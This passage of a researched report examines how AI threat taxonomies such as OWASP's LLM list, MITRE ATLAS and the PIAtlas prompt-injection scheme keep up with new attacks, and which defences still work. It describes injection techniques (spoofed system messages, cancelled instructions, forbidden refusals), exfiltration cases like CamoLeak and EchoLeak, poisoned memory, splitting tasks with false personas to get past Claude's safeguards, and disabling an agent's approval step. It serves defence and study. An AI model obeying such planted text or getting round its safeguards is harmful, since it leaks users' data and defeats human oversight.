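An attacker can also use an AI system as a tool against an ordinary target. OWASP's lists cover risks to AI applications and agents, so they have no entry for a break-in at a company that uses no AI itself. New editions will not fill this gap unless OWASP changes the lists' scope.

ATT&CK is better suited to these cases because it classifies what intruders do, whatever tools they use. Its April 2026 release added an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, human operators used agents based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The operators divided the attacks into small tasks and used false personas to get past the model's safeguards. VentureBeat reports that the agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

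MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure in its October 2026 release. Gambit Security found the breach while testing new ways to search for intruders. According to VentureBeat, the breach exposed the records of 195 million taxpayers.

ATLAS covers some attacks of this kind, but unevenly. It has listed the use of language models for targeted phishing since October 2023, but added phishing with deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people) only in April 2026. The deepfake entry cites a fraud in which the engineering firm Arup reportedly lost $25 million to a fake video of its finance chief. Yet MITRE labels the technique "Feasible", meaning shown to work in research, rather than the higher level "Realized", meaning used by attackers in real incidents.

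A team can respond to such a break-in even without an AI category for it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK's techniques to classify a year of real attacks by people using AI. A team can investigate stolen passwords or copied files in the usual way without knowing that an AI agent was involved, but it may misjudge the attacker. Guru and colleagues question whether technical sophistication or the number of techniques shows how dangerous an attacker is, presumably because AI can supply both to someone with little skill.

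## How fast do lists of AI threats go out of date?

A threat list can go out of date when it omits attacks now in use, when an entry's wording becomes too narrow, or when its ranking no longer matches where the damage occurs. Adding entries fixes only the first problem. Since its 2025 edition, OWASP's list for language-model applications has mostly needed rewording and reordering, while more detailed catalogues keep gaining entries. How quickly a list goes out of date therefore depends a good deal on how finely it divides attacks.

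### Three editions of OWASP's list

OWASP published the list in August 2023, November 2024 (as the 2025 edition) and August 2026. The first edition had to last about 15 months and the second about 20. Respan traces the current entries back through the earlier editions:

| 2026 entry | 2026 rank | 2025 rank | 2023 rank | Earlier name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 6 | |
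| Excessive Agency | 3 | 6 | 8 | |
| Supply Chain | 4 | 3 | 5 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (2023) |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 5 | 4 | 3 | Training Data Poisoning (2023) |
| Unbounded Consumption | 6 | 10 | 4 | Model Denial of Service (2023) |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 | 9 | Overreliance (2023) |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 8 | 7 | none | System Prompt Leakage (2025) |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9 | 8 | none | |
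| Improper Output Handling | 10 | 5 | 2 | Insecure Output Handling (2023) |

The 2025 edition changed the categories most. It added entries for leaked system prompts and for embeddings, and removed two others because the list always has ten. OWASP merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and split Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. A plugin lets a model use an outside service, much like the tools agents use now. Five months after OWASP dropped the plugin entry, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that used poisoned tool descriptions. The old entry might not have covered it, but it was the only entry named after the component involved.

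Most of the new names in the 2025 edition reflected a change of scope. For example, Overreliance, which described a user's mistake, became Misinformation, which describes the model's output. NIST's taxonomy changed in a similar way. Its first edition, from January 2024, listed "abuse" as one of an attacker's goals against generative AI, and its 2025 edition replaced that with "misuse".

In the 2026 edition, OWASP kept all ten categories and renamed one, but it also widened some entries whose names stayed the same. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, Unbounded Consumption now mentions stolen credentials as one way to run up a victim's costs, the method the LLMjacking attackers used. Improper Output Handling now covers programs that automatically load images named in a model's answer, which attackers can use to steal data.

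The ranking was more stable in 2026 than the number of changes suggests. Eight of the ten entries changed position, but six are still in the same order if Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption, Misinformation and Improper Output Handling are left out. A lower rank doesn't mean a smaller risk. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened it. Advait Patel, who created the security tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

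OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so an entry's identifier changes when its rank does. LLM06 meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. An old finding labelled "LLM06" is therefore ambiguous unless someone also recorded the year. Only LLM01 has kept its meaning through all three editions.

### New attacks in old categories

OWASP's separate list for agents added ten entries, which doubled the number of categories in the 13 months to December 2025. A reader who looks only at the 2026 edition might conclude that no category was missing.

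OWASP also added risks that had no entry of their own to existing entries. These included hidden instructions in images, misuse of fine-tuning, misrepresented model files (now under Supply Chain), and insecure code written by AI assistants (now under Improper Output Handling). Respan reports OWASP's view that such incidents were happening before the list covered them.

A more detailed taxonomy would need new entries more often. OWASP covers prompt injection with one category, while CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* names more than 185 techniques. A new way to hide an instruction would add an entry to CrowdStrike's list, but OWASP might only add a sentence to its existing category.

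Broad categories also last because people can nearly always find one that roughly fits. According to Claw Times, OWASP's review of exploits from early 2026 described eight major incidents and mapped each to both lists. One was the breach of Mexican government agencies, in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance and exploit development. Neither list was written for attacks that use AI only as a tool. If Claw Times describes the mapping correctly, the incident still got labels from both lists, so counting labels would not reveal that it didn't fit.

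### Checking the ranking against incidents

OWASP based its first two rankings on practitioners' judgment alone. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking. The project took 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and used classifiers to find the 6,639 with enough detail to sort.

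If those classifiers could not answer "none of these", the counts for the named categories include any attacks of unlisted types. Wilson said the 1,075 records were excluded because they lacked detail, and did not mention any well-documented incidents that fitted no category.

OWASP seems to have had more than ten categories to choose from. It found that prompt injection would drop out of the top ten if incident counts alone decided the ranking. At least ten other categories must therefore have had more incidents, so OWASP must have counted eleven or more. The extra categories may have included some of the risks that it later merged into existing entries.

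OWASP gave the vote three times as much weight as the incident record, but it can't simply have taken a weighted average of the ranks. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the record, so its average would have been at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked near the top on both measures and would almost certainly have ranked above it. A weighted sum of scores could produce the published order, which puts prompt injection first. For example, if prompt injection scored 95 out of 100 in the vote and 10 on incidents, while another risk scored 70 and 80, their totals would be 73.75 and 72.5.

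Misinformation had the opposite pattern. Voters put it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top of the incident record, and it finished seventh overall. Patel attributes the gap to the difference between what practitioners worry about and what has caused harm. The choice of databases probably matters too. False outputs need no attacker, so databases of AI harms typically include them, but many would never appear in a vulnerability database. A different mix of databases could have changed the ranking even if the actual harms had been the same.

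### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, argues that few clean exploits reach a public database because teams "fight injection hard". OWASP calls this a defense effect. If OWASP is right, the low count reflects the effort put into defense, and teams would be wrong to relax because of it.

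Defences could have this effect without stopping injection itself. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a deceived agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database, the result is a log entry rather than a breach. Such successful injections would rarely appear in public records.

Other statements about the 2026 edition fit this explanation less well. The training company HackerDNA reports in its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that OWASP admits, in its guidance on prompt injection, that there is no reliable way to prevent it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers improve their techniques faster than models learn to detect them. Excessive Agency rose to third place partly because agents with too much access had caused damage in recorded incidents. If many organisations still give agents too much access, limited access can't be what keeps most injections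 out of the record.

OWASP's corpus may also show few injections because many were labelled as something else. Many injections fit Excessive Agency too, and a classifier that gives one label may pick the one that describes the visible damage rather than the cause. Vulnerability databases list some prompt injection flaws as ordinary command injection, because MITRE once advised analysts to file most of them that way.

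Researchers could test the two explanations by sampling incidents filed under Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure and checking how many began with injected text. A large share would suggest that labelling is the explanation, while a small share, together with company logs showing many blocked or harmless injections, would support OWASP's.

One public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, is well suited to the first half of this test. It records the method of attack separately from the OWASP category, each incident can have several OWASP labels, and contributors are instructed to leave a field empty if they are unsure. But researchers would first have to separate its entries by source. Besides real incidents, it has one entry for each test in garak, NVIDIA's tool for finding weaknesses in language models, so a simple count would partly measure how many tests NVIDIA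 has written.

### How quickly the technique catalogues grow

ATLAS and ATT&CK have no fixed length, so their growth should be a better sign of how many attacks earlier versions lacked. ATLAS grew from 30 techniques when MITRE (2021) launched its website that June to 66 in the September 2025 release, an increase of 120 percent in just over four years. MITRE has added more since, such as AI Agent Clickbait.

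In October 2022, Virkud and colleagues counted 191 techniques in ATT&CK's main catalogue, which covers company networks. MITRE's April 2026 release had 222, and its October release had 227. ATT&CK therefore gained 36 techniques in about four years, the same number as ATLAS, but grew by only 19 percent. An old copy of ATLAS lacks a much larger share of the current catalogue than a copy of ATT&CK of the same age.

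These figures depend on the curators' work as well as the attackers'. Seven of the 36 techniques that ATLAS gained came in the September 2025 release, which MITRE wrote with Zenity. Without that collaboration, MITRE might have added them later, though the attacks would still have existed. MITRE's update history shows no ATLAS updates between March and October 2024, although LLMjacking and poisoned memory both became public that May. Some new entries in a young catalogue also describe methods that were known for years, because its curators are still adding older attacks.

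Technique counts in ATT&CK's smaller catalogues sometimes change for editorial reasons. The catalogue for mobile devices grew from 77 techniques to 78 in October 2026 because MITRE restored one that it had withdrawn several versions earlier. In April, MITRE had turned nine techniques for industrial control systems into narrower entries under broader ones, which lowers the number of techniques without removing any knowledge. Between the two releases, the industrial catalogue went from 79 techniques to 78 while its detection analytics rose from 96 to 302, a change that the technique count doesn't reflect.

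### New attacks in research papers

Research papers offer a measure that doesn't depend on one organisation's release notes. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract attacks from 932 papers published since the start of 2023. They included only attacks on a model in use, not attacks on its training. Gemini found 6,366 mentions, which the researchers reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging duplicates and alternative names. They arranged these in a taxonomy of 507 narrow categories, 106 of which they added for attacks that none of the papers mentioned.

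Iyer and colleagues conclude that about 18 percent of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy, but their figure is the share of all attack mentions in which the paper presented the attack as its own contribution rather than taking it from earlier work. Gemini classified each mention, and 1,173 of the 6,366 (18.4 percent) were presented as new. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with four old ones has a rate of 20 percent. Comparing it with nine old ones would lower the rate to 10 percent, even though the paper would have contributed just as much.

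The number of new attacks per paper, calculated here from the published counts, avoids that problem. The table leaves out the first half of 2023, which had only three papers:

| Half-year | Papers with attacks | Attacks presented as new | Share of mentions | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 42 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| 2024, first | 74 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| 2024, second | 120 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
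| 2025, first | 183 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| 2025, second | 182 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| 2026, first | 259 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The number of attacks presented as new was 3.5 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2024, even though the researchers accessed their source database in April, before the 2026 period ended. The average paper introduces about as many attacks as two years ago, but there are far more papers. The testing company Promptfoo runs the database and has not published rules for including papers, so some of the growth may come from more thorough collecting.

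Gemini probably also missed some new attacks. An expert read 13 of the papers and found that Gemini had identified 76 of the 85 attacks described in enough detail to count. All nine that it missed were lesser known.

### How sorting hides what is new

A new attack doesn't necessarily need a new category. Iyer and colleagues matched 2,360 of the 2,521 attacks to a category and discarded the other 161 as out of scope or not really attacks. But they had built the taxonomy from the same papers and instructed the model to return exactly one category for each attack. Almost any attack will seem to fit under those conditions, so the matches don't show that the taxonomy was complete.

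The evidence of new attacks is inside the categories. Sixty are catch-alls that each hold at least ten different techniques. The largest covers images altered to mislead a model and holds 126 techniques, 40 of which papers had presented as new. In the six categories with the most new attacks, about half of the attacks were new. Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting these categories, for example by separating small printed patches from changes spread across a whole image.

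Duplicate names make a field look more inventive than it is, which is the opposite of the error that catch-all categories cause. GCG, a method that automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request, appears under 29 names in 376 papers, so a program that counted names would count it as 29 attacks. The two errors do not necessarily cancel out.

Iyer and colleagues also sorted the attacks into a grid of four goals and six methods, then checked which of its 24 cells the public benchmarks test. HarmBench, a collection of tests for jailbreaks, covers four cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test indirect injection against agents, cover the same two other cells. Together, these three main benchmarks cover at most 25 percent of the grid, and three further benchmarks cover no additional cells.

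The six covered cells contain about 80 percent of the taxonomy's categories, because researchers have concentrated on the same kinds of attack as the benchmarks. The result therefore looks very different if larger cells count for more. But no benchmark tests attacks that slow a service down or run up its costs. One published attack of this kind made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as much text while their answers stayed correct. The existing benchmarks check whether an answer is harmful, so they would count that attack as unsuccessful.

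The taxonomy's grid has no category in the cell for stealing information through indirect injection, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test such attacks, and EchoLeak was one in a real product. The researchers attribute the empty cell to limits of their collection. It seems at least as likely that papers did describe such attacks and the classifier placed them under tool hijacking, which contains 45 of the 49 categories for indirect injection.

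### Estimating the chance of a new type

A team can estimate from its own records how often to expect something new. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If a team has recorded N incidents, and n₁ types appear only once among them, the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is roughly:

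P(new type) ≈ n₁ / N

If 12 of 200 incidents are each the only one of their type, the estimated chance that the next incident will be a new type is 12/200, or 6 percent. This works because any of the 200 could have arrived last, and those 12 are the ones that would then have been new. Over the next 50 incidents, the team should expect up to three new types. Because the estimate rests on only 12 types, chance could easily move it up or down by a couple of percentage points.

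The estimated chance of a new type depends heavily on how analysts label incidents. If they had filed nine of the 12 unusual incidents under prompt injection, the closest category, only three types would appear once and the estimate would fall to 1.5 percent. If they had instead given ten different names to ten other incidents of the same attack, the number of types seen once would rise from 12 to 22 and the estimate to 11 percent. The method is useless when the list of categories is short. OWASP sorted 6,639 incidents into a small number of broad categories, and if each category has at least two incidents, the estimate is zero whatever attackers are doing.

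Attackers also break the formula's assumption that each incident is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of attacks. Suppose 80 of the 200 incidents were of one common type, and the team finds a way to block it. If those attackers give up, the estimate for the remaining incidents rises from 6 percent to 12/120, or 10 percent. If they look for another way in, the true chance may be even higher, because they now have a reason to try something the team hasn't seen.

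Attackers also copy each other, so a method that works can go from one incident to hundreds within weeks. Giving an assistant a memory also allows a type of attack that could not have appeared in the company's earlier records. The estimate is therefore most useful as a rough minimum for a system that isn't changing much. It covers only the number of new types, not the damage they do.

### Has AI made new attacks more frequent?

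ATT&CK has so far grown at about its usual pace, even though attackers and researchers now use AI systems to find attacks. It gained 36 techniques in the four years to October 2026, an average of 4.5 per half-year, and five in the most recent half-year, some of them AI-focused. Lists could still be going out of date sooner, because curators can review only so many techniques at a time and the total might not rise quickly even if attackers were discovering more.

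In Iyer and colleagues' data, the share of attack mentions presented as new rose from 14.7 percent in late 2024 to 20.4 percent in early 2026. AI-driven discovery could have contributed, but so could the spread of agents, which gave researchers new things to attack. Attacks that get a model to produce forbidden content fell from 92 to 74 percent of distinct attacks between late 2023 and early 2026, while attacks that take over a system or its tools rose from 5 to 16 percent. OWASP's additions follow the same pattern, since the embeddings entry and the whole agentic list cover features that applications had recently gained.

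Automated methods of generating attacks are common. Iyer and colleagues found methods for generating attacks in 606 papers, and 36 of their categories cover methods that use a language model as the attacker. Papers presented the method as new in only 11 percent of mentions, compared with 24.5 percent for attacks, and the researchers infer that work on these methods has moved from discovery to refinement. These figures don't show whether the methods find new types of attack. An automated search may produce thousands of prompts of one known type, which would be a single entry in a taxonomy.

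The Mexican breach supports the narrower conclusion that AI can speed up an intrusion. Faster exploit development shortens the time defenders have to respond even if every exploit belongs to a listed category. To find out whether AI also produces new categories, someone would have to record whether a person or an AI system first found each attack. Iyer and colleagues have released their attack records with the source papers, so other researchers could check those papers.

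## Can a taxonomy be designed to cope with attacks nobody has seen?

No taxonomy can describe an attack before anyone has thought of it, but a well-designed one can keep people from putting an unlisted attack in the wrong category. The main designs differ in how much they record about such an attack and how much work they require from the people who label it. Faster updates shorten the time an attack stays unlisted. Some defences work without a category because they limit what a deceived model can do.

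### A residual category that somebody reads

An "other" category is easy to add, but it is useful only if somebody reads the cases filed there. A review trigger is a rule that requires this. For example, a team might review its "other" cases whenever three similar ones arrive within 90 days, or as soon as one causes serious damage. Each record needs a short description and the original text or logs so that a reviewer can compare cases.

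The threshold determines how long a new attack goes unreviewed. If the threshold is three cases and the attack happens once a month, review starts two months after the first case. A team could instead review every case immediately, which is easy with 20 "other" cases a year but not with 20,000.

The trigger never fires if analysts file the new attack under the nearest named category. To catch such mistakes, a team can also reread a random sample of the cases filed under existing names. Suppose 10 of the 500 cases under prompt injection are really a new kind of attack. A reviewer who rereads 25 of the 500 has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Rereading 100 raises the chance to about 90 percent but takes four times as much work.

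### Several independent labels

An incident form can have separate fields for how an attack arrived, how its text was written, whether it persists, and what it achieved. If these fields have six, six, three and four possible answers, 19 labels can describe 432 combinations. A new combination of familiar parts needs no new category. If one part is new, the other labels are still correct. An analyst who had never heard of poisoned memory could have recorded that hidden text arrived in a document and led to data theft, and would have had to fill in the persistence field.

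More labels give labellers more chances to disagree. Damianakis and Psounis measured this while sorting attack texts into six classes, where one text can belong to several. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, and one of the researchers labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed on 97.7 percent of the individual yes-or-no decisions, but on the complete set of classes for only 87.3 percent of the texts. When they labelled by 34 finer techniques, their complete sets matched for only 56 percent of the texts.

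Giving an incident several labels also complicates counting and routing. If 100 incidents have 230 labels between them, a chart of labels doesn't show how many incidents there were. A ticketing system needs a rule for which label determines who handles the incident.

### Six classes from six decisions

The six classes come from PIAtlas, the taxonomy of prompt injection that Damianakis and Psounis released in October 2026. They started with the model instead of a list of known attacks, and asked what an attacker could change in the text, other than the request itself, to make the model comply. The request might be, for example, that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outsider.

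To answer this, the researchers describe how a model handles an instruction as six decisions, each based on a different part of the text. This is a simplified account of how models behave, not of their internal structure.

| The model's decision | What the attacker changes | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text | How legible it is | Obfuscation | Writing the command in code |
| Attributes it to a source | Its apparent source | Structural Spoofing | Imitating a system message |
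| Recognises an instruction and ranks it against others | The instruction itself | Instruction Manipulation | Cancelling earlier instructions |
| Weighs the reasons to comply | The reason given | Social Engineering | Claiming to be the user's boss |
| Judges the request in its situation | The situation | Scenario Framing | Claiming that this is only a simulation |
| Chooses the form of its response | The form required | Output Coercion | Forbidding a refusal |

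The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class has its own kind of defence. For example, a filter can counter obfuscation by decoding text before checking it, and checking the model's answer helps against output coercion.

When an attack is new only in its wording, PIAtlas can handle it better than a list of names can. An analyst can work out which part of the text influences the model, choose the class and look up the defence. For example, some attackers fill a prompt with many invented exchanges in which the assistant complies. Damianakis and Psounis classify this as Structural Spoofing because the exchanges imitate a real conversation.

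They add a new class only if it meets four conditions:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. It can't become a technique of an existing class without changing the mechanism.
3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. The defence that targets it differs from the defences for the existing classes.

A candidate that fails either of the first two conditions becomes a technique or sub-technique. The third condition keeps out one-off cases, but it also means that a new class cannot be added until it has a third source. The fourth ensures that a new class changes what defenders do. Read strictly, though, it would exclude attacks that nobody knows how to counter, for which a warning might matter most.

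### A hard hypothesis to refute

Damianakis and Psounis call the coverage of their six classes a hypothesis that evidence could refute. To check it, they went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. They placed 779 (52 percent) in at least one of the six. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the route by which the text arrived.

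This result is partly built into the rules. Annotators test for Instruction Manipulation last, and since every injection gives an instruction, any text that passes no other test goes there. An attack that worked in a completely new way would therefore get the label for a plain command. The class is in effect a catch-all. It includes 99.2 percent of the attack templates from existing benchmarks, and about 38 percent of the templates belong to no other class.

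The labelling couldn't have revealed a new technique either, because Claude had to choose from the 34 already listed. The researchers looked for gaps when they compared their scheme with the others, but they could exclude a category by classing it as delivery, goal or search method. These exclusions are reasonable for a taxonomy of wording, but they make it unlikely that any category would count against the theory.

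Experiments on the texts labelled only as Instruction Manipulation, which seem to contain nothing but a plain command, would test it better. Researchers could compare how often a model obeys each text with how often it obeys the same request as a bare command. If a text worked much more often than the bare command, they could remove parts of it one at a time to find out why. The cause might be a seventh mechanism, or one of the six that was missing from the text's labels.

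### What existing tests leave out

PIAtlas is already useful for finding gaps in tests. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks, which they call curated because the benchmarks' designers chose them. They also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could change their approach after seeing how its defences responded. The table shows the percentage of templates in each class:

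| Source | Instruction Manipulation | Structural Spoofing | Obfuscation | Social Engineering | Scenario Framing | Output Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent Security Bench | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| All curated templates | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| LLMail-Inject | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

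The four agent benchmarks at the top each use only two to four classes, counting only classes that appear in at least 5 percent of a benchmark's templates. None of them contains a scenario-framed attack. A defence could do very well on Agent Security Bench without facing an encoded command or a false claim of authority.

The largest difference is in obfuscation, which appears in 69 percent of the competition templates and 5 percent of the curated ones. Correcting for labelling errors changes these figures to 63.2 and 4.6 percent, so errors in Claude's labels do not explain the gap. However, the competition encouraged obfuscation because several of its defences examined incoming text. Only 1.4 percent of LLMail-Inject's distinct submissions achieved their goal, so the table shows what attackers tried, whether or not it worked.

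A benchmark can imitate a persistent attacker. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes a test for web-browsing agents that begins with an injection found on a page. If the attack fails, one model reviews what the agent did and another rewrites the injection. This repeats until the attack succeeds or the attempts run out. The search can produce wording that no benchmark designer thought of, but it starts from a known attack, so it may never reach a very different one.

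### New routes for old wording

PIAtlas deliberately leaves out delivery, and much of the novelty in real attacks is in delivery. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that none used more than three of their classes. Many combined a simple command with an ingenious way to hide it or send out the stolen data.

In the CamoLeak attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, the attacker used a hidden comment to make the assistant display a series of images, one for each character of the stolen text. Loading the images revealed the text to the attacker. PIAtlas classifies the attack under Instruction Manipulation and Output Coercion. Both labels are correct, but a defender who had only those labels might overlook the images.

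PIAtlas also treats poisoned memory as a new channel for familiar wording, so a planted memory and an ordinary injection can have identical labels. Categories derived from a theory of how attacks work can cover only the part of an attack that the theory describes. A team could use PIAtlas to label an attack's wording, and record delivery and persistence as separate labels on the same form.

### More frequent editions

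If attacks appeared at random times and maintainers added each one to the next edition, the average wait would be half the time between editions. That would be about two weeks with the monthly releases Cunningham and Dotter describe for ATLAS, and three months with a half-yearly schedule like ATT&CK's. For OWASP's list for language-model applications, whose latest edition came about 20 months after the previous one, it would be about ten months.

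Poisoned memory took 16 months to reach ATLAS, but MITRE lists four other updates during that time, so the release schedule has not been the main cause of delay. Before an attack is added, somebody has to submit it and the curators have to decide whether it is distinct enough for an entry. The new submission process that Cunningham and Dotter describe may therefore help as much as the monthly schedule. Their project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and helped produce ATLAS's first Rapid Response Report, a faster way to analyse major incidents.

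An attack can be documented within days. MITRE published its investigation of OpenClaw six days after the most recent of the four attacks it covered.

The rules for admitting entries also affect how quickly a taxonomy can add new attacks. ATLAS can accept a technique that has worked only in research, because it labels each entry by the strength of its evidence. Users who want only established threats can filter out the rest. PIAtlas requires three independent sources for a new class, which makes its top level more stable but slower to cover new kinds of attack.

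Every new edition also creates work for the organisations that use the list, as the split of ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic did. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (Bergeron, 2025) presents tools that combine a detailed list of changes between versions with an editor for updating mappings. These tools reduce the work, but a person still has to decide where each old label belongs after such a split.

### Detectors that read a written policy

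Detectors such as gpt-oss-safeguard apply a policy that the developer writes, so the developer can add a rule without retraining the detector. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, as is usually the case with a new attack.

Current models follow long policies unreliably. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules of an accompanying policy each one broke. The policies had three levels of difficulty. At the first, each rule stood alone. The second added exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user mentions location data. The third kept this structure but used invented concepts, so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned about safety in training. The table shows how often a model identified exactly the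 right set of broken rules:

| Level | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Exact match is a strict standard because a single mistake counts as failure, and the policies averaged 16 rules at the first level, 29 at the second and 33 at the third. A rough calculation from the published error rates suggests GPT-5.5 made about 4 wrong decisions per 100 rules at each of the first two levels, and 6 to 9 at the third. Its drop from 54.0 to 35.3 percent may therefore come mostly from the longer policies. The invented concepts do seem to have been harder, though, which is a bad sign for rules about attacks that a model has never encountered.

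Asking gpt-oss-safeguard about one rule at a time helped it greatly at the second level, but this method requires 29 checks for a policy with 29 rules. Zhang and colleagues tested rules about content, such as privacy and fraud, so the results may not carry over exactly to types of attack. The tests date from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

*LPG* (2026) reports that detectors that wrote out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower than those that didn't. Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning improved GPT-5.5's results mainly at the harder levels, so a team can't simply turn it off. According to TechInformed, OpenAI suggests running a light filter first and sending only selected cases to the slower model. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still outperform that model on some complex risks.

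*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) organises the policies as a tree that a team can edit. Its detector first finds the branch that applies, then judges the text by that policy alone. A separate gate approves or rejects an agent's actions. The gate averaged 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language model trained as a judge, and the researchers observed no policy violations with either.

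Easy editing also creates a risk, because a badly worded rule can start blocking customers within minutes. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a detector in commercial use whose developers treat each new version as a configuration change that a colleague has to review. The paper reports that the detector wrongly blocks less than 1 percent of requests and wrongly allows less than 2 percent. Those figures cover malicious users and off-topic requests, but not instructions hidden in documents.

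A written policy shortens the time between discovering an attack and checking for it. It can help before the attack is discovered only if an existing rule happens to be broad enough to cover it.

### Detectors that learn from a few examples

Another method, Rapid Response, retrains a detector soon after an attack gets past it. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a person or a check on the model's output first flags a jailbreak that the detector missed. A second language model then writes many variations of it, and the developers train the detector on these. Anthropic uses the method in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more capable models.

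Huang and colleagues tried it on Llama Guard 4 with 300 examples from each of three jailbreak methods. The second model produced about three variations of each example, and the researchers added 3,000 harmless prompts. They trained the detector until it was at least 90 percent accurate on separate examples of each method. The test shows that the detector can learn a new method from hundreds of examples, but not how well it would do with five. They also found that attackers can poison the update process so that the new detector blocks harmless requests or misses jailbreaks.

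Someone therefore has to check where the new examples came from before using them. The update, like any retraining, also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, which is easier if the attack produces obviously forbidden text than if it quietly changes a recommendation.

Attackers can adapt to the updated detector too. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies that tested published defences against attackers who kept adjusting their methods. In one study, all eight defences against indirect injection failed more than half the time. In the other, attackers got past twelve jailbreak defences more than 90 percent of the time. The defences that hold up tend to depend on something an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from.

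### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that defenders can contain prompt injection but not eliminate it. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said so publicly. In its 2026 list, quoted in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, OWASP advises developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to build the system so that "nothing important breaks."

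A common rule of thumb is that an agent becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the usual kind of data theft, whatever wording the attacker uses. For example, an assistant that summarises outside documents can work without access to the customer database, and one that needs the database may not need to send email.

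For agents that need all three, information-flow control records where each piece of data came from. If the assistant reads a supplier's document and writes a note based on it, the note keeps the label "untrusted". The system can then stop anything with that label from determining where a private file is sent. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so persuading the model is not enough to break it. Damianakis and Psounis mention two related approaches: CaMeL, a system that controls how instructions and data move through an agent, and a published set of safe design patterns.

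OpenClaw had no such separation. MITRE found that it stored web pages, users' commands and the output of add-ons in the same memory, with no expiry date and no record of how far to trust each item. MITRE recommends restricting an agent's use of tools when it is handling untrusted data, and lists this measure under five techniques, from prompt injection to the destruction of data. A team that adopted it would have some protection against all five, and probably against a technique that nobody has named yet.

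An attacker may still get around these defences by using actions that the system permits. The EchoLeak attack sent stolen data out through an image request to an approved address. In an attack on Anthropic's Claude, the attacker's instructions sent files to an approved upload service. So a list of safe destinations, like a list of attacks, can have gaps.

Restrictions also don't stop a model from giving a false answer. A poisoned document can make an assistant recommend the wrong supplier even if the assistant calls no tools and moves no private data. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only attacks on an agent's actions and data flows, and leave the model as easy to confuse as before.

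Asking a person to approve risky actions can stop some attacks that the taxonomy misses, but people who see fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Approval also has to be outside the agent's control. In one of the OpenClaw attacks, the attacker could turn off the approval step.

### Why keep a closed list?

Even with such defences, the main reason to keep a fixed list is that people in different organisations need to refer to the same thing. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "a common language", and a vendor and a customer can both look up the same technique number. If everyone invented labels as needed, one attack could easily end up with dozens of names, as viruses did.

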